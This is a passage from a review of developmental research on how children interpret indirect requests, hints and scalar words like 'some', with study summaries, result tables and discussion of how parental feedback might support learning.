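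Carrell (1981), in *Children's understanding of indirect requests*, found that children had similar difficulty when a request's wording suggested the wrong action. She asked children aged four to seven to colour a circle red or blue, using 40 forms that ranged from "Can you color the circle blue?" to "I'll be very happy if you make the circle blue". Half of the requests were worded positively but meant that the child should not use the named colour. For example, "Should you color the circle blue?" was a request for red. According to Marocchini and colleagues, four-year-olds chose the right colour 64.5% of the time overall, five-year-olds 73.5%, six-year-olds 78% and seven-year-olds 92%. On the requests that meant the opposite colour, the four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance.

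The children had to colour the circle either way, so an urge to act could not have produced these scores. But Carrell told them in advance that they would hear requests, so she tested whether they knew what was being requested, not whether they could recognise a request. She also found that children had more trouble with questions than with statements. The order of difficulty was very similar for children and adults, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the sentences themselves.

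"Do you have…?" takes much longer to master, because it can be either a real question or a request to hand something over. In *Interpreting and responding to spoken language*, Abbeduto, Nuccio and colleagues (1992) tested 12 children at each of ages 6, 7, 9 and 11, and 12 adults. In a role-playing task, the noun after "have" indicated the speaker's goal, and so whether "yes" would be enough. A broad category could also make "yes" misleading. To take an invented example, a shopkeeper who has only bananas and answers "yes" to "Do you have fruit?" implies a much better selection. Only the 11-year-olds and adults used the speaker's choice of noun and considered what "yes" would imply. Six-year-olds have heard "Do you have…?" thousands of times, so familiarity with the phrase evidently isn't enough to work out a purpose that changes from one occasion to the next.

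In most studies, children also learn to understand hints late. Marocchini and colleagues review an experiment by Elrod in which children aged three to six heard stories that ended with a remark such as "Those cookies are for our guests tonight", and then chose what happened next. Children under five did not understand that this meant leaving the cookies alone. In another experiment they review, Bucciarelli and colleagues used hints such as "Excuse me, I am studying", meant as a request for quiet. Children just under three interpreted hints correctly 38% of the time, those around five 43% of the time, and six- and seven-year-olds 68% of the time. The children chose from four pictures, so guessing would have given 25%. Marocchini and colleagues conclude that children begin to master hints at around seven or eight.

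This is hard to reconcile with the three-year-olds who put a hat on Mr Potato Head. The task probably explains much of the difference. Those children were already adding parts to the toy, so the remark suggested what they could do next. A child who hears a story has to imagine the setting and work out what one character wants from another.

Stories also leave out the looks and gestures that usually accompany a hint. In *Broadening the units of analysis in communication*, Kelly showed 29 children aged three to five short videos in which, for example, a mother says "Don't forget, it's raining" to a child who is about to leave for school. In one version she keeps her hands at her sides, and in the other she looks at the raincoat and points to it. The children then said what they thought she wanted. The gesture did not significantly affect how often they realised that she wanted some action,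 but it helped those over about four identify the right one. Without it, a child might sensibly but wrongly say that the mother wanted the boy to take the umbrella. In a second experiment, Kelly made the requests to the children in person and again found that pointing helped.

Psychologists have often claimed that young children rely mainly on the situation, while older ones pay more attention to the words. *Literal meaning and context categories in the attribution of communicative intentions* (Bosco, Bucciarelli and Bara, 2003) tested this with 72 children aged three to seven in Turin. The experimenters made the words and the situation conflict, for instance by asking for "the teddy bear that is on the chair" when the chair held only a doll. A child who handed over the doll was following the situation, while one who searched for a teddy bear was following the words.

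| What conflicted with the words | Responses that followed the situation | Change with age |
|---|---|---|
| The objects available | 42% | Older children followed the words more |
| The distance between people and objects | 63% | No significant change |
| The order of events | 66% | Differences, but no steady trend |
| What the speaker had said before | 22% | Older children followed the words more |
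| What the speaker was doing | 49% | No significant change |
| The speaker's social status | 62% | Older children followed the situation more |

The results support the general claim for available objects and for earlier conversation, but they contradict it for social status. Six- and seven-year-olds may know more about who is allowed to tell whom what to do. The low figure for earlier conversation fits Allen's finding that much younger children ignored what the experimenter had just been talking about.

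The percentages may not apply to ordinary requests, though, because the children had unusually good reasons to distrust the speaker's words and to act even if they had no idea what she meant. The experimenters told them that she had hit her head and was confused, that they should do what they thought best, and that they must always do something or she would get angry.

### When children misread the experimenter

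A test question is also a kind of request, and children can fail a test because they misunderstand what the experimenter wants. The best-known dispute concerns the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's conservation task. An experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters and asks whether they contain the same number. After the child says yes, the experimenter spreads out one row and repeats the question. Children under about six or seven tend to say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they did not yet understand that rearranging objects doesn't change how many there are.

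However, a child who expects an adult's question to be relevant has a reason to change the answer. The adult has deliberately altered one row and then asked about the rows, so the question seems to be about the alteration. In the mid-1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson made the change look accidental by having a "naughty teddy" escape from its box and disturb the counters. Far more children aged four to six then said the number was still the same.

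Repeating a question can cause a similar misunderstanding, because adults often ask again when they didn't like the first answer. Susan Rose and Marion Blank left out the question before the rearrangement and found that six-year-olds made fewer mistakes. Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant found the same effect in 1984 with a larger group of children aged five to eight. But older children did better than younger ones even with a single question, so misreading the experimenter did not explain all the errors.

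Later experiments with the teddy did not always produce such a large improvement. A more serious objection to the original result is that the teddy's mischief may distract children from the counters, or suggest that they should ignore what happened. They would then say "the same" whether or not they understood number. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by having the teddy change the number of counters, and found that the accident could then lead children to the wrong answer. A fair version of the task therefore needs some trials in which "the same" is wrong.

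The French psychologist Guy Politzer has made a similar argument about another of Piaget's tasks, as Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020) explain in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*. An experimenter shows a child five asters and three tulips and asks whether there are more asters or more flowers. Children under eight typically answer "asters", as if the question compared the asters with the other flowers. When Politzer made the question clearer, children began to succeed at five or six. This kind of explanation can be made to fit almost any wrong answer, by supposing that the child understood a different question. Politzer tries to avoid this by predicting which interpretation children at a given stage will find most relevant.

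Baratgin and colleagues apply the argument to the standard test of theory of mind. In this test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a blue one. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds usually choose the blue cupboard, and the traditional explanation is that they don't yet understand that Maxi can believe something false. But three-year-olds are used to teachers telling them a story and then checking whether they followed it, so they may think the experimenter wants to know whether they noticed that the chocolate moved.

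To make that interpretation less likely, Baratgin and colleagues had a small humanoid robot ask the question. They presented the robot as ignorant and slow but eager to learn, and made the child its teacher. Sixty-two three-year-olds heard the usual story and question, either from the robot or from a human experimenter. A significantly larger share answered correctly when the robot asked.

This is good evidence that the usual procedure underestimates some three-year-olds, but it doesn't identify the cause. The robot differed from the adult in its appearance and supposed knowledge, and the child had a different role. An ignorant questioner might also want to know where the chocolate is, which would favour the wrong answer. Other psychologists attribute the usual mistake to the effort of holding back what one knows. They point out that much younger children seem to pass versions that measure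 where they look or what they do instead of asking them a question, although other laboratories have had trouble reproducing some of those results.

If Baratgin and colleagues are right, researchers should also be careful about using the test to explain how children understand speakers. A child who does well on both the Maxi question and indirect requests may be good at reasoning about beliefs, or simply good at working out what adults are asking.

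### What compliance shows

A child who doesn't do as asked may still have understood the request, like the five-year-old with the tablet. Kissine and colleagues therefore call compliance "a particularly severe measure of understanding". They suggest that some of the younger children who left Mr Potato Head without a hat may not have wanted an adult to interfere with their game.

Compliance can also make a child seem to understand more than they do. Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) note that children from 14 months will help someone who is struggling but hasn't communicated with them. A child who fetches an object after a hint may therefore have noticed a need without recognising a request. Bosco and colleagues describe an experiment by Reeder and Wakefield in which children heard requests, questions and offers as whole sentences, as final noun phrases only, or as distorted recordings. Three-year-olds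 interpreted the reduced versions almost as well as the whole sentences, while four-year-olds did worse with the reduced versions. The younger children apparently inferred most of the meaning from the situation.

Asking children what a speaker meant avoids the problem of willingness but makes the task harder in other ways. In *Comprehension of indirect answers*, Huang and Finestack (2023) played short exchanges to 48 children aged 5 to 10. In one, someone asked "Are you feeling hungry?" and was told "I just came from a pizza party". The children said whether the answer meant yes or no and explained how they knew. Those aged 5 to 8 were right about 85% of the time, but 5- and 6-year-olds gave an adequate explanation only 32% of the time. Requiring an explanation would therefore make these younger children seem to understand far less than their yes-or-no answers suggest.

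Comparing how a child responds to the same words in different situations gives better evidence than seeing the child comply once. The three-year-olds who put a hat on the toy but ignored the remark about the magazine must have used something besides the words. Kissine and colleagues leave open what that was. The children may have considered what each adult intended, or they may have taken whatever meaning was most obvious from their own position in the game.

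## Experiments on children's implicatures and sense of conversational rules

A child who ignores a hint may have understood it but not wanted to help. Willingness matters much less when an experimenter asks whether the child agrees with the sentence "Some giraffes have long necks". The sentence is true but underinformative, so a listener who takes "some" to imply "not all" should reject it. The psychologist Ira Noveck tested such sentences in an experiment published in 2001, and called children "more logical than adults". *Children's Interpretation of Sentences Containing Multiple Scalar Terms* (Bill, Pagliarini and colleagues, 2021) reports that Noveck's French-speaking adults rejected the sentences 69% of the time, the ten-year-olds 15% and the eight-year-olds 11%.

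The children had no story or picture to go on, and no idea why anyone would make such a remark about giraffes. When Maria Teresa Guasti and colleagues repeated the experiment in Italian in 2005, seven-year-olds did just as badly. But when children of that age watched a story acted out with toys and then judged a puppet's description of it, almost all of them rejected "some" where "all" was true. *Scalar Implicatures in Child Language* (Foppolo, Guasti and Chierchia, 2012) reviews this and many similar results. The age at which children seem to succeed depends heavily on what the experimenter asks them to do.

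### Judging a puppet's description

Papafragou and Musolino, in *Scalar implicatures*, told stories to 30 Greek-speaking five-year-olds, testing ten children on each of three words. In one story, three horses jumped over a fence, and a puppet, Minnie, said, "Some of the horses jumped over the fence." The experimenter asked whether Minnie had answered well. Children said no to the "some" sentences 12.5% of the time and adults 92.5%. The results were similar when Minnie said that a girl had "started" a puzzle that she had finished. The children judged 90% of the control sentences correctly, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

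The children did much better with numbers. When three horses jumped and Minnie said that two of the horses had jumped, children objected 65% of the time. Their objections may not depend on an implicature, though. If "two" means exactly two, a child can reject the sentence without thinking about what else Minnie could have said.

In a second experiment, Papafragou and Musolino first trained 30 more five-year-olds to notice poor descriptions, such as Minnie calling a toy dog "a little animal with four legs". They also turned the stories into challenges in which the amount mattered. For example, Mickey had to throw three hoops around a pole, and Minnie commented on how well he had done. Children now rejected "some" 52.5% of the time. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one helped. Children didn't start correcting descriptions that were already good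 enough, although the training could have taught them to look for mistakes.

Foppolo and colleagues compared Italian children of several ages on the same stories. In one, five Smurfs could travel by boat or car, and all five took the boat. A puppet then said that some Smurfs had gone on a boat. Four-year-olds rejected sentences like this 43% of the time, five-year-olds 42%, six-year-olds 83%, seven-year-olds 84% and adults 87%.

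Almost every child either always drew the inference or never did, so the average of a little under half doesn't describe a typical five-year-old. Of the 25 four- and five-year-olds, 12 accepted all five underinformative sentences, 12 rejected all five, and one gave a mix of answers. Bill and colleagues found a similar split among English-speaking children. The averages for younger children therefore mostly reflect how many of them consistently respond as adults do. Some four-year-olds already do, while two of the 12 six-year-olds in the Italian experiment never did.

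The Italian five-year-olds still did far better than the untrained Greek ones. Foppolo and colleagues think this is because their stories had five characters instead of three. With only three horses, a speaker would naturally say how many jumped, so "some" is an odd choice whether or not they all did.

The delay appears in more than one language. In similar judgement tasks, English-speaking five-year-olds rejected "some" 26% of the time and Spanish-speaking children 36%. Children also master some weak words later than others. German seven-year-olds interpreted "some" as adults do, but failed to infer from "may" or "maybe" that something wasn't certain. Schaeken and colleagues found that even Dutch-speaking 11-year-olds had more trouble choosing between "sometimes", "often" and "always" than between "some", "many" and "all".

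### Asking in other ways

Many children who accept "some" when "all" is true know that "all" would be better. Foppolo and colleagues retested 17 five-year-olds who had accepted such weak sentences, showing them pictures described by two puppets. One puppet said that some chipmunks were taking a shower, and the other said that all of them were. The children chose the better description more than 95% of the time. Schaeken and colleagues found the same rate for "all" over "some" among 59 Dutch-speaking five-year-olds. They also included choices in which neither description fitted well, and the children still made the more suitable choice 87% of the time overall.

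But a child can do this by comparing two sentences, without inferring anything from "some" on its own. In their 2011 experiments, Napoleon Katsos and Dorothy Bishop had children judge one description at a time. In one experiment, English-speaking five-year-olds had to call a character's description right or wrong, and they rejected only 26% of the weak descriptions. In another, children could reward the character with a small, medium or huge strawberry. For weak descriptions, 89% gave the medium one, much as adults did. They gave the small strawberry for false descriptions. The children had evidently noticed that the weak descriptions were poor, but didn't think they were bad enough to call wrong.

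Nausicaa Pouscoulous and colleagues (2007) asked children to act on a sentence instead of judging it. Each of five boxes contained a token, and the experimenter said in French, "I would like some boxes to contain a token." About two-thirds of four-year-olds took at least one token out, which fits reading "some" as "not all". But some may have done so because they assumed that a request calls for action and were reluctant to leave the boxes alone. Eliatamby and Prasada, in *Group Construal and Preschoolers' Generation of Scalar Implicatures*, point out that the children were also helped by having already followed instructions with "all" and "no", which showed them that the number of full boxes mattered.

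In the tasks with a puppet, children could see the whole scene, so they already knew that every Smurf had taken the boat. In a picture-choice task, they have to use the inference to work out what the speaker means. In *Implicit alternatives insufficient for children's implicatures with some*, Aravind and de Villiers followed 353 children in Texas and Florida for about two and a half years. Each time they were tested, the children heard "Some cars are red" and "Some birds are blue" and chose one of four pictures for each sentence. For the first sentence, one picture showed only some of the cars in red, one showed all of them in red, one showed none in red, and one showed every car only partly red.

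| Average age | Chose the "some but not all" picture | Chose the "all" picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 27% | 54% |
| 5.1 | 36% | 48% |
| 6.1 | 55% | 30% |
| 7.1 | 80% | 12% |

Most of the youngest children preferred the picture where every car was red, so they weren't guessing, even though their score was close to the 25% expected by chance. They seem to have been looking for the picture with the most red cars.

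Other children have succeeded at a similar task earlier. According to Eliatamby and Prasada, Katsos and Bishop's five-year-olds correctly picked the scene for "Mr. Caveman took some of the carrots" from four possibilities. The phrase "some of the carrots" refers to a definite set, whereas "some cars" does not. Aravind and de Villiers note that children may have seen their two main pictures as three red cars and five red cars, and never thought of the word "all".

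### Watching where children look

Choosing a picture gives a child time to change their mind, so Huang and Snedeker, in *Semantic Meaning and Pragmatic Interpretation in 5-Year-Olds*, used eye tracking to see what happens within the first second. In one display, a girl had two of four socks, a boy had the other two, and another girl had all three soccer balls. The child heard "Point to the girl that has some of the socks." Because "socks" and "soccer balls" begin with the same sound, the start of the noun doesn't identify the girl. A listener who infers "not all" from "some" can rule out the girl with all the soccer balls before hearing the end of the word.

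Adults began to look more at the girl with the socks about 600 milliseconds after the start of "some", before the noun identified her. Five-year-olds didn't do so until about 1,200 milliseconds, well after the noun. With "all" and "three" they took as little as 400 milliseconds, so they could follow the instructions and move their eyes in time. They also understood the literal meaning of "some". In a second experiment, the other girl had nothing, and children quickly used that meaning to rule her out.

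This is strong evidence that five-year-olds don't usually make the inference as fast as adults do. Nobody asked them to criticise a speaker, so leniency or misunderstanding what counted as a good answer can't explain the result. It is weaker evidence that they can't make the inference at all, because the rest of the noun was about to identify the girl and a child could just wait for it.

Recordings of brain activity suggest that children become sensitive to implicatures earlier. Panizza, Onea and Mani (2021), in *Early ERP Evidence for Children's and Adult's Sensitivity to Scalar Implicatures*, played sentences with "some" to three- and four-year-olds looking at pictures. The children's brain responses differed depending on whether "some" suited the picture, in some places as early as 100 milliseconds after the word. Panizza and colleagues conclude that even children this young quickly reach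 the interpretation that fits the context. But the responses could also differ because "some" is an unusual word for that picture, which would mean the children noticed a poor description without working out what it implies.

### Contrasts that only the situation supplies

Children seem to manage ad hoc implicatures much earlier. In 2015, Alex Stiller and colleagues tested young children on the example of the friend with glasses, adding a plain face as a third choice. Three- and four-year-olds chose the face with only glasses about 75% of the time, while two-year-olds chose at random.

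In *Sources of developmental change in pragmatic inferences about scalar terms*, Horowitz and Frank compared ad hoc and scalar implicatures in the same 48 four-year-olds. The children saw one book cover with four dogs, one with four cats, and one with two cats and two birds. When the experimenter said, "On the cover of my book, there are cats", the children nearly always chose the cover with only cats. When she said that some of the pictures were cats, which implies the mixed cover, they did no better than chance overall. In a second experiment without the ad hoc sentences, four-year-olds did better with "some", but still not well.

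The usual explanation is that children can see the contrast in the pictures but have to think of the word "all" themselves. A simpler explanation for this result is that some children may always point to the cover with the most cats, which would make them get the ad hoc question right and the question about "some" wrong. They would also get "none of the pictures are cats" wrong, and Horowitz and Frank did find that children who had trouble with "some" tended to have trouble with "none". Horowitz and Frank suggest instead that children may be learning how both "none" and "all" contrast with "some", or that a general ability such as self-control is responsible.

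Looking for the most cats doesn't explain the results of the experiment with the faces, because the two faces with glasses have the same number of pairs. Children could still solve that one by picking the face that best matches the description, with no extra features. That takes some sense of contrast, but they don't have to ask why the speaker left out the hat.

Another early success has a similar weakness. Anna Papafragou and Niki Tantalou told children aged four to six that a puppet would get a prize for finishing a job, such as colouring four stars. When the puppet came back, someone asked whether it had coloured the stars, and it said, "I colored some." The children withheld the prize 77.5% of the time. Foppolo and colleagues point out that a plain "yes" would have earned the prize. Children may treat any other answer as a sign that the job isn't finished, without working out what "some"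 implies.

Katsos and Bishop raise a similar doubt about the experiments with puppets. A child who rejects "some" because the mouse picked up all the carrots may only have noticed that the speaker could have said more. Foppolo and colleagues reply that recognising this is the same as drawing the implicature. That seems too quick, because finding a remark odd isn't the same as learning something from it, as with the empty plate of cookies. The picture and eye-tracking tasks come closer to testing whether children learn something from "some". Children generally take longer to succeed at these tasks than at choosing the better of two descriptions.

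### Why children answer literally

The most influential explanation, which David Barner, Neon Brooks and Alan Bale proposed in 2011, is that children don't think of the alternatives. Schaeken and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cookie Monster held all three available pieces of fruit. Most four-year-olds said yes when asked whether he was holding only some of the food, but nearly all of them said no when asked whether he was holding only the banana and the apple. The word "only" tells the listener to exclude other possibilities, so these children didn't need to infer anything about the speaker's intentions. They could exclude possibilities when they knew which ones to exclude, but "some" apparently didn't make them think of "all".

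This would explain why some implicatures with complicated derivations come early. Bill and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyn Tieu and colleagues with 22 Mandarin-speaking children aged three and four. A puppet said that Kung Fu Panda "may push the green car or the orange car", which implies that he is free to choose either. When he was allowed to push only one, children rejected the sentence 91% of the time. But they inferred "not both" from "or" only 18% of the time. A child can draw the first inference using parts of the sentence, such as "may push the green car", but has to replace "or" with "and" to draw the second. Five-year-olds showed a similar difference with "The bear took a cup or a plate". They inferred that the speaker didn't know which about 76% of the time, and "not both" only about 30%.

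Supplying the missing word often doesn't solve the problem, which suggests that its absence isn't the only cause. Foppolo and colleagues had a puppet correctly describe one part of a story with "all" just before it described another part with "some". Five-year-olds rejected "some" 42% of the time, the same rate as before. Bill and colleagues tested a sentence that contained a similar word, "Every pig carried some of his rocks", and found no evidence that "every" helped. Children tended to infer that none of the pigs had carried all of its rocks, while adults inferred only that not every pig had.

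Hearing "all" did help in another of the Italian experiments, where a puppet used it once correctly and once wrongly, saying for example that a dwarf had picked up all the carrots when he had picked up three out of five. Afterwards, 40 five-year-olds rejected underinformative uses of "some" 72.5% of the time. In 2016, Dimitrios Skordos and Anna Papafragou tested when hearing "all" helps, using imaginary creatures called blickets. "All of the blickets have bones" helped when it was false because only three out of four had one, but not when it was false because they had umbrellas instead. Sentences with "none" helped too, although a listener can't infer "not all" from "some" by denying "none".

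The successful versions all showed children that the amount mattered. Young children therefore seem to have at least two difficulties. They don't readily think of "all", and even when they have just heard it, they may not realise that the experimenter cares about the difference between "some" and "all". The second difficulty resembles the misunderstandings in Piaget's tasks, where children gave a sensible answer to a question the experimenter hadn't meant to ask.

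Katsos and Bishop propose that children notice weak statements but tolerate them. The medium strawberries support this, and tolerance could account for much of the gap between adults and children in right-or-wrong tasks. It can't account for the eye-tracking results, or for the four-year-olds who preferred the picture in which all the cars were red, since there was nothing to tolerate. Bill and colleagues object that tolerance should affect every implicature equally, yet children rejected the sentence about Kung Fu Panda. But a tolerant child might reasonably reject that sentence and still accept "some" for "all", because telling someone they may do something forbidden is more misleading.

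Children's limited capacity to process information may also play a part. Aravind and de Villiers found that children who were better at holding back a response at about five also tended to do better with "some", though the statistical evidence was borderline and there was no such link eight months earlier. Foppolo and colleagues compare the inference to seeing both animals in the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit. Five-year-olds can switch between the two only after someone tells them that both are there. That fits with most children sticking to one answer for the whole session. But general processing limits don't explain why the same children find one implicature easy and another hard, unless the effort comes from finding a missing word.

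Eliatamby and Prasada propose that children and adults often mean different things by "some". In "Some kids were selling cookies", the word introduces a few children. In "Some of the kids were selling cookies", it picks out part of a particular group. Only the second use contrasts with "all", so a child who takes "some" to mean "a few" has no reason to think of "all". English-speaking adults know that "of the" marks the second use. Children get little practice with it, because parents say "some of the" in only about 5% of their uses of "some" with plural nouns. Only about 6.5% of parents' uses of "some" imply "not all".

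If so, children should do better when they see the things in front of them as a group. Eliatamby and Prasada showed children either four animals or 20, assuming that people see four things as individuals and 20 as a group. A puppet then said, for example, that some of the birds had a bow when all of them did. With 20 animals, four-year-olds rejected the sentence 75% of the time, about as often as adults. With four animals, they accepted it much more often. In a second experiment, the experimenter showed other four-year-olds only four animals and asked, "What kind of family is this?" These children rejected "some" 73% of the time, far more often than children who hadn't heard the animals called a family. The children in both experiments heard all the sentences with "some" before any with "all", so the earlier sentences hadn't given them "all" as an alternative.

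These are impressive results for four-year-olds, but the figures are probably too high for the age group as a whole. Eliatamby and Prasada excluded children who misunderstood the plain uses of "some" and "all", which removed 30 of the 80 four-year-olds in the first experiment and 29 of the 88 children in the second. They excluded similar numbers from each condition, so the comparisons are still fair. Five-year-olds also did well with only four animals, which the theory didn't predict and most earlier experiments hadn't found. Asking about a family may also have helped by drawing attention to the whole set, which would suggest that it mattered whether every animal had a bow.

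Spanish allows an informal check, because it has separate words for the two uses of "some". Spanish-speaking children heard *algunos de los*, which refers to part of a group, and still rejected only 36% of the weak sentences. Either they hadn't yet learned the difference between the two words, or knowing it isn't enough to make children reject such sentences.

### Recognising a silly answer

A child could also accept weak sentences because they don't yet expect speakers to follow Grice's maxims. Luca Surian, Simon Baron-Cohen and Heather van der Lely introduced the Conversational Violations Test in 1996 to test for this expectation. In the version that Foppolo and colleagues used, children watched 25 short exchanges between three dolls. One doll asked a question, the other two answered, and the child pointed to the one that had said something silly or rude. For example, when one doll asked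 what the others had had for lunch, one answered "Some food" and the other "A pizza". There were five exchanges for each type of violation: too little information, too much information, untruth, irrelevance and rudeness. Politeness isn't one of Grice's four main categories, and this version had no items for manner, which is.

Foppolo and colleagues gave the test to the same 24 Italian five-year-olds who had judged a puppet's sentences with "some of the" two weeks before. Only nine had rejected those sentences, yet the group averaged 22 out of 25 on the conversational test, and no child scored below 17. Guessing would give 12 or 13. The children's scores didn't predict who had rejected "some", even when the researchers counted only the ten exchanges about the amount of information. Most of these children could therefore recognise "Some food" as a poor answer about lunch while accepting "some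 of the Smurfs" as a good description of all of them.

This makes it unlikely that five-year-olds accept weak sentences because they have no idea that speakers should be informative. But the conversational test is easier because the child hears a good answer next to the bad one, as in the contest between puppets. "A pizza" shows the child what the first doll could have said. High scores also make a correlation harder to detect.

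Other groups of children have found the test harder. Typically developing children in the 1996 study averaged 17 out of 25, although they were nearly a year older than the Italian five-year-olds. In a later study by Michael Siegal, Laura Iozzi and Surian, Italian five-year-olds averaged 18.6, and children of the same age who spoke Slovenian and Italian averaged 21. Speaking two languages may make children pay more attention to how people answer, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

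These totals don't show which maxims children learn early and which late. A child who understood four of the five rules perfectly and guessed on the other would average 22.5, slightly more than the Italian group did. To put the maxims in order, researchers have to compare scores for individual maxims and check that the items are equally difficult.

The main results for each inference and task are below. Where a row gives several ages, the results are in the same order.

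| Inference | Task | Age and language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" to "not all" | Judge a sentence on its own (Noveck) | 8 and 10, French | Rejected 11% and 15% |
| | Judge a puppet's description (Papafragou and Musolino) | 5, Greek | Rejected 12.5%, or 52.5% with training and new stories |
| | The same (Foppolo and colleagues) | 4, 5, 6 and 7, Italian | Rejected 43%, 42%, 83% and 84% |
| | The same, with 20 animals or a "family" of four (Eliatamby and Prasada) | 4, English | Rejected 75% and 73% |
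| | Choose the better description (Schaeken and colleagues) | 5, Dutch | 95% chose "all" over "some" |
| | Give a small, medium or huge reward (Katsos and Bishop) | 5, English | 89% gave the medium one |
| | Choose one of four pictures (Aravind and de Villiers) | 4, 5, 6 and 7, English | 27%, 36%, 55% and 80% correct |
| | Eye tracking (Huang and Snedeker) | 5, English | No sign of the inference before the noun gave the answer |
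| Ad hoc | Choose one of three faces (Stiller and colleagues) | 3 and 4, English | About 75% correct |
| Free choice from "or" | Judge a puppet's description (Tieu and colleagues) | 3 and 4, Mandarin | Rejected 91% |
| Broken conversational rules | Point to the silly or rude answer (Foppolo and colleagues) | 5, Italian | 22 out of 25 on average |

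## Studies of what helps children learn to infer intent

Experiments show roughly when children begin to understand hints and weak words such as "some", but not what children learn this from. They might learn from hearing how people use requests and weak words, or from what happens when a conversation goes wrong. Alternatively, they might have heard enough by age four and need only better memory or more self-control to use it.

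### The requests children hear

Child Trends' *Mothers' Social Regulatory Language to Young Children in Family Settings* (1994) describes conversations between British mothers and their two children, one aged two and the other four or five. A quarter of what the mothers said to the children was meant to regulate their behaviour, and the two-year-olds heard more of this than the older children. Mothers used commands more than any other form of regulatory language with both age groups.

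In *Clause types and speech acts in speech to children*, Zaitsu, Wehbe and colleagues found that the form of a parent's sentence is usually a good guide to its purpose. Parents mostly use statements to tell children things, questions to ask them things and imperatives to request things, so a child who took every sentence at face value would usually be right about what the parent meant.

Mothers also seem to adjust how much they leave unsaid. *Do what I mean, not what I say!* examines the requests for action that mothers made to 40 children aged 18 months to three and a half. The children who seemed least able to draw inferences heard the most explicit requests, and they could understand most of these without inferring anything. When mothers repeated a request, they changed it in ways that fitted the same pattern. If a parent says "Your shoes are in the hall", gets no response, and then says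 "Put your shoes away", the child hears a hint followed by its meaning, which could help the child learn to interpret hints.

Family recordings are harder to interpret because parents adjust their hints to what their children understand. If children who hear many hints are good at understanding them, practice may have helped, or their parents may hint more because the children already understand.

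A child can hear several kinds of request during the same activity. In *Sex Differences in Parental Directives to Young Children*, Bellinger and Gleason (1982) watched ten children aged two and a half to five do a construction task with each parent separately. Fathers gave more instructions than mothers. They also relied more on both commands, such as "Put the screw in", and hints, such as "The wheel's going to fall off." Mothers relied more on questions such as "Can you put the screw in?" Ten families are too few to say much about fathers in general. But the hints came during a shared task, like the remark about Mr Potato Head's missing hat, so the children could see what needed doing.

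Children get much less practice with "some" in the sense of "not all". Eiteljoerge, Pouscoulous and Lieven (2018), in *Some Pieces Are Missing*, collected 5,276 uses of "some" by five English children between the ages of two and five, and 9,030 by their mothers. They judged from context how likely each speaker was to mean "not all". "Want some banana", for example, is just a request for banana. The children began to use "some" to imply "not all" during their third year, about as rarely as their mothers did. The mothers used it this way more often as the children got older.

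That is well before most children draw the inference in experiments, possibly because a speaker already knows what she means, while a listener has to work it out. But a two-year-old who asks for "some of these" and leaves the rest may not have meant to imply anything about the rest. The researchers could judge only whether an implicature was plausible, so the recordings don't prove that the children understood it.

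### What happens when a child isn't understood

Children also learn how well they have expressed themselves. *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk." The parent replies "Hm?", and the child tries again with "I need some milk." Parents don't often correct grammar explicitly, but this parent's puzzlement gives the child a reason to change the sentence.

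Parents can respond to what a child says by asking for clarification ("Hm?", "What?" or "Which one?"), acknowledging it with a nod or a relevant reply, or rephrasing it, as when they answer "He falled" with "Yes, he fell." *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (Bala, Heim and colleagues, 2026) describes parents rephrasing and affirming children's questions and answers, and demonstrating how an adult would ask or answer.

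Communicative feedback is any signal that shows a speaker whether the listener has understood. *Communicative Feedback in language acquisition* proposes that children use such signals to improve their language. A child who wants to get a message across tends to repeat what worked and change what didn't. A listener who rephrases the child's message can both signal whether it was understood and supply the words the child could have used.

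In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) looked for this process in transcripts of 326 English-speaking children aged 10 months to four years. They extracted 367,774 sequences, each containing something the child said, the adult's response or silence, and what the child said next. They classed responses that came within a second as prompt, and used a computer program to identify the clarification requests.

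Adults responded promptly to speech, including babbling, 13 percentage points more often than to sounds such as crying or laughing. After a prompt response to speech, the child's next sound was also speech more often, but only by one percentage point. Adults were also more likely to respond promptly when they understood what the child had said, and more likely to ask for clarification when they didn't. Both patterns held across the ages studied, so adults' reactions contain information that a child could learn from.

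Nikolaus and colleagues found that after a clarification request, children's next utterance was more often intelligible than the one before, and the improvement was larger than after other responses. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because parents tend to say "What?" after an especially unclear utterance, and the next one would probably be clearer even if they had said nothing. Utterances that got other responses were clearer to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also measured only the next utterance, so the children may not have learned anything lasting.

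Clarification requests made up less than 1% of the sequences. Transcripts leave out puzzled faces and other silent signals, so children probably get more of this feedback than that. Still, the study is about whether adults could make out the child's words. A child might learn from "Which one?" that listeners can't always tell what a speaker has in mind, and apply that when listening to others. The transcripts don't show whether children do this.

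### Toddlers with purposes of their own

Children communicate often, long before they can explain themselves clearly. In *Growing Communicators*, Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai (2026) analysed an hour of video of each of 47 New York children at home, aged 13, 18 or 23 months. They recorded every time a child started an exchange by pointing, reaching, giving someone an object or holding one out, and judged what the child wanted. The children started these exchanges roughly once a minute.

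Half of these gestures seemed intended to share interest, attention or a feeling, and 40% were requests for an object or action. Children used another 8% to seek information or help, and fewer than 2% to offer information. The figure for sharing is probably a little high, because the researchers assumed that a child wanted to share something whenever the purpose was unclear. The proportions did not differ significantly between the age groups, but with so few children the study could have detected only large differences.

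Adults acknowledged 98% of the children's attempts. Karadağ and colleagues counted "No, you can't get it" as an acknowledgement, since the parent had understood the request. Toddlers therefore get many chances to learn that a person can recognise a wish without granting it. Making so many requests may also help them guess why someone else is pointing at an object or holding out a hand, although an observational study can't establish that.

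Laboratory experiments had shown that 12-month-olds can point to tell an adult where something is. At home, only 18 of the 47 children volunteered information during the hour, for example by pointing to a finger and saying "hurt". But 38 gave information when a parent asked a question without knowing the answer. The researchers did not count answers to questions like "Where is the ball?" when parent and child were looking at the same picture book, because the parent was teaching rather than seeking information.

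### Language, memory and theory of mind

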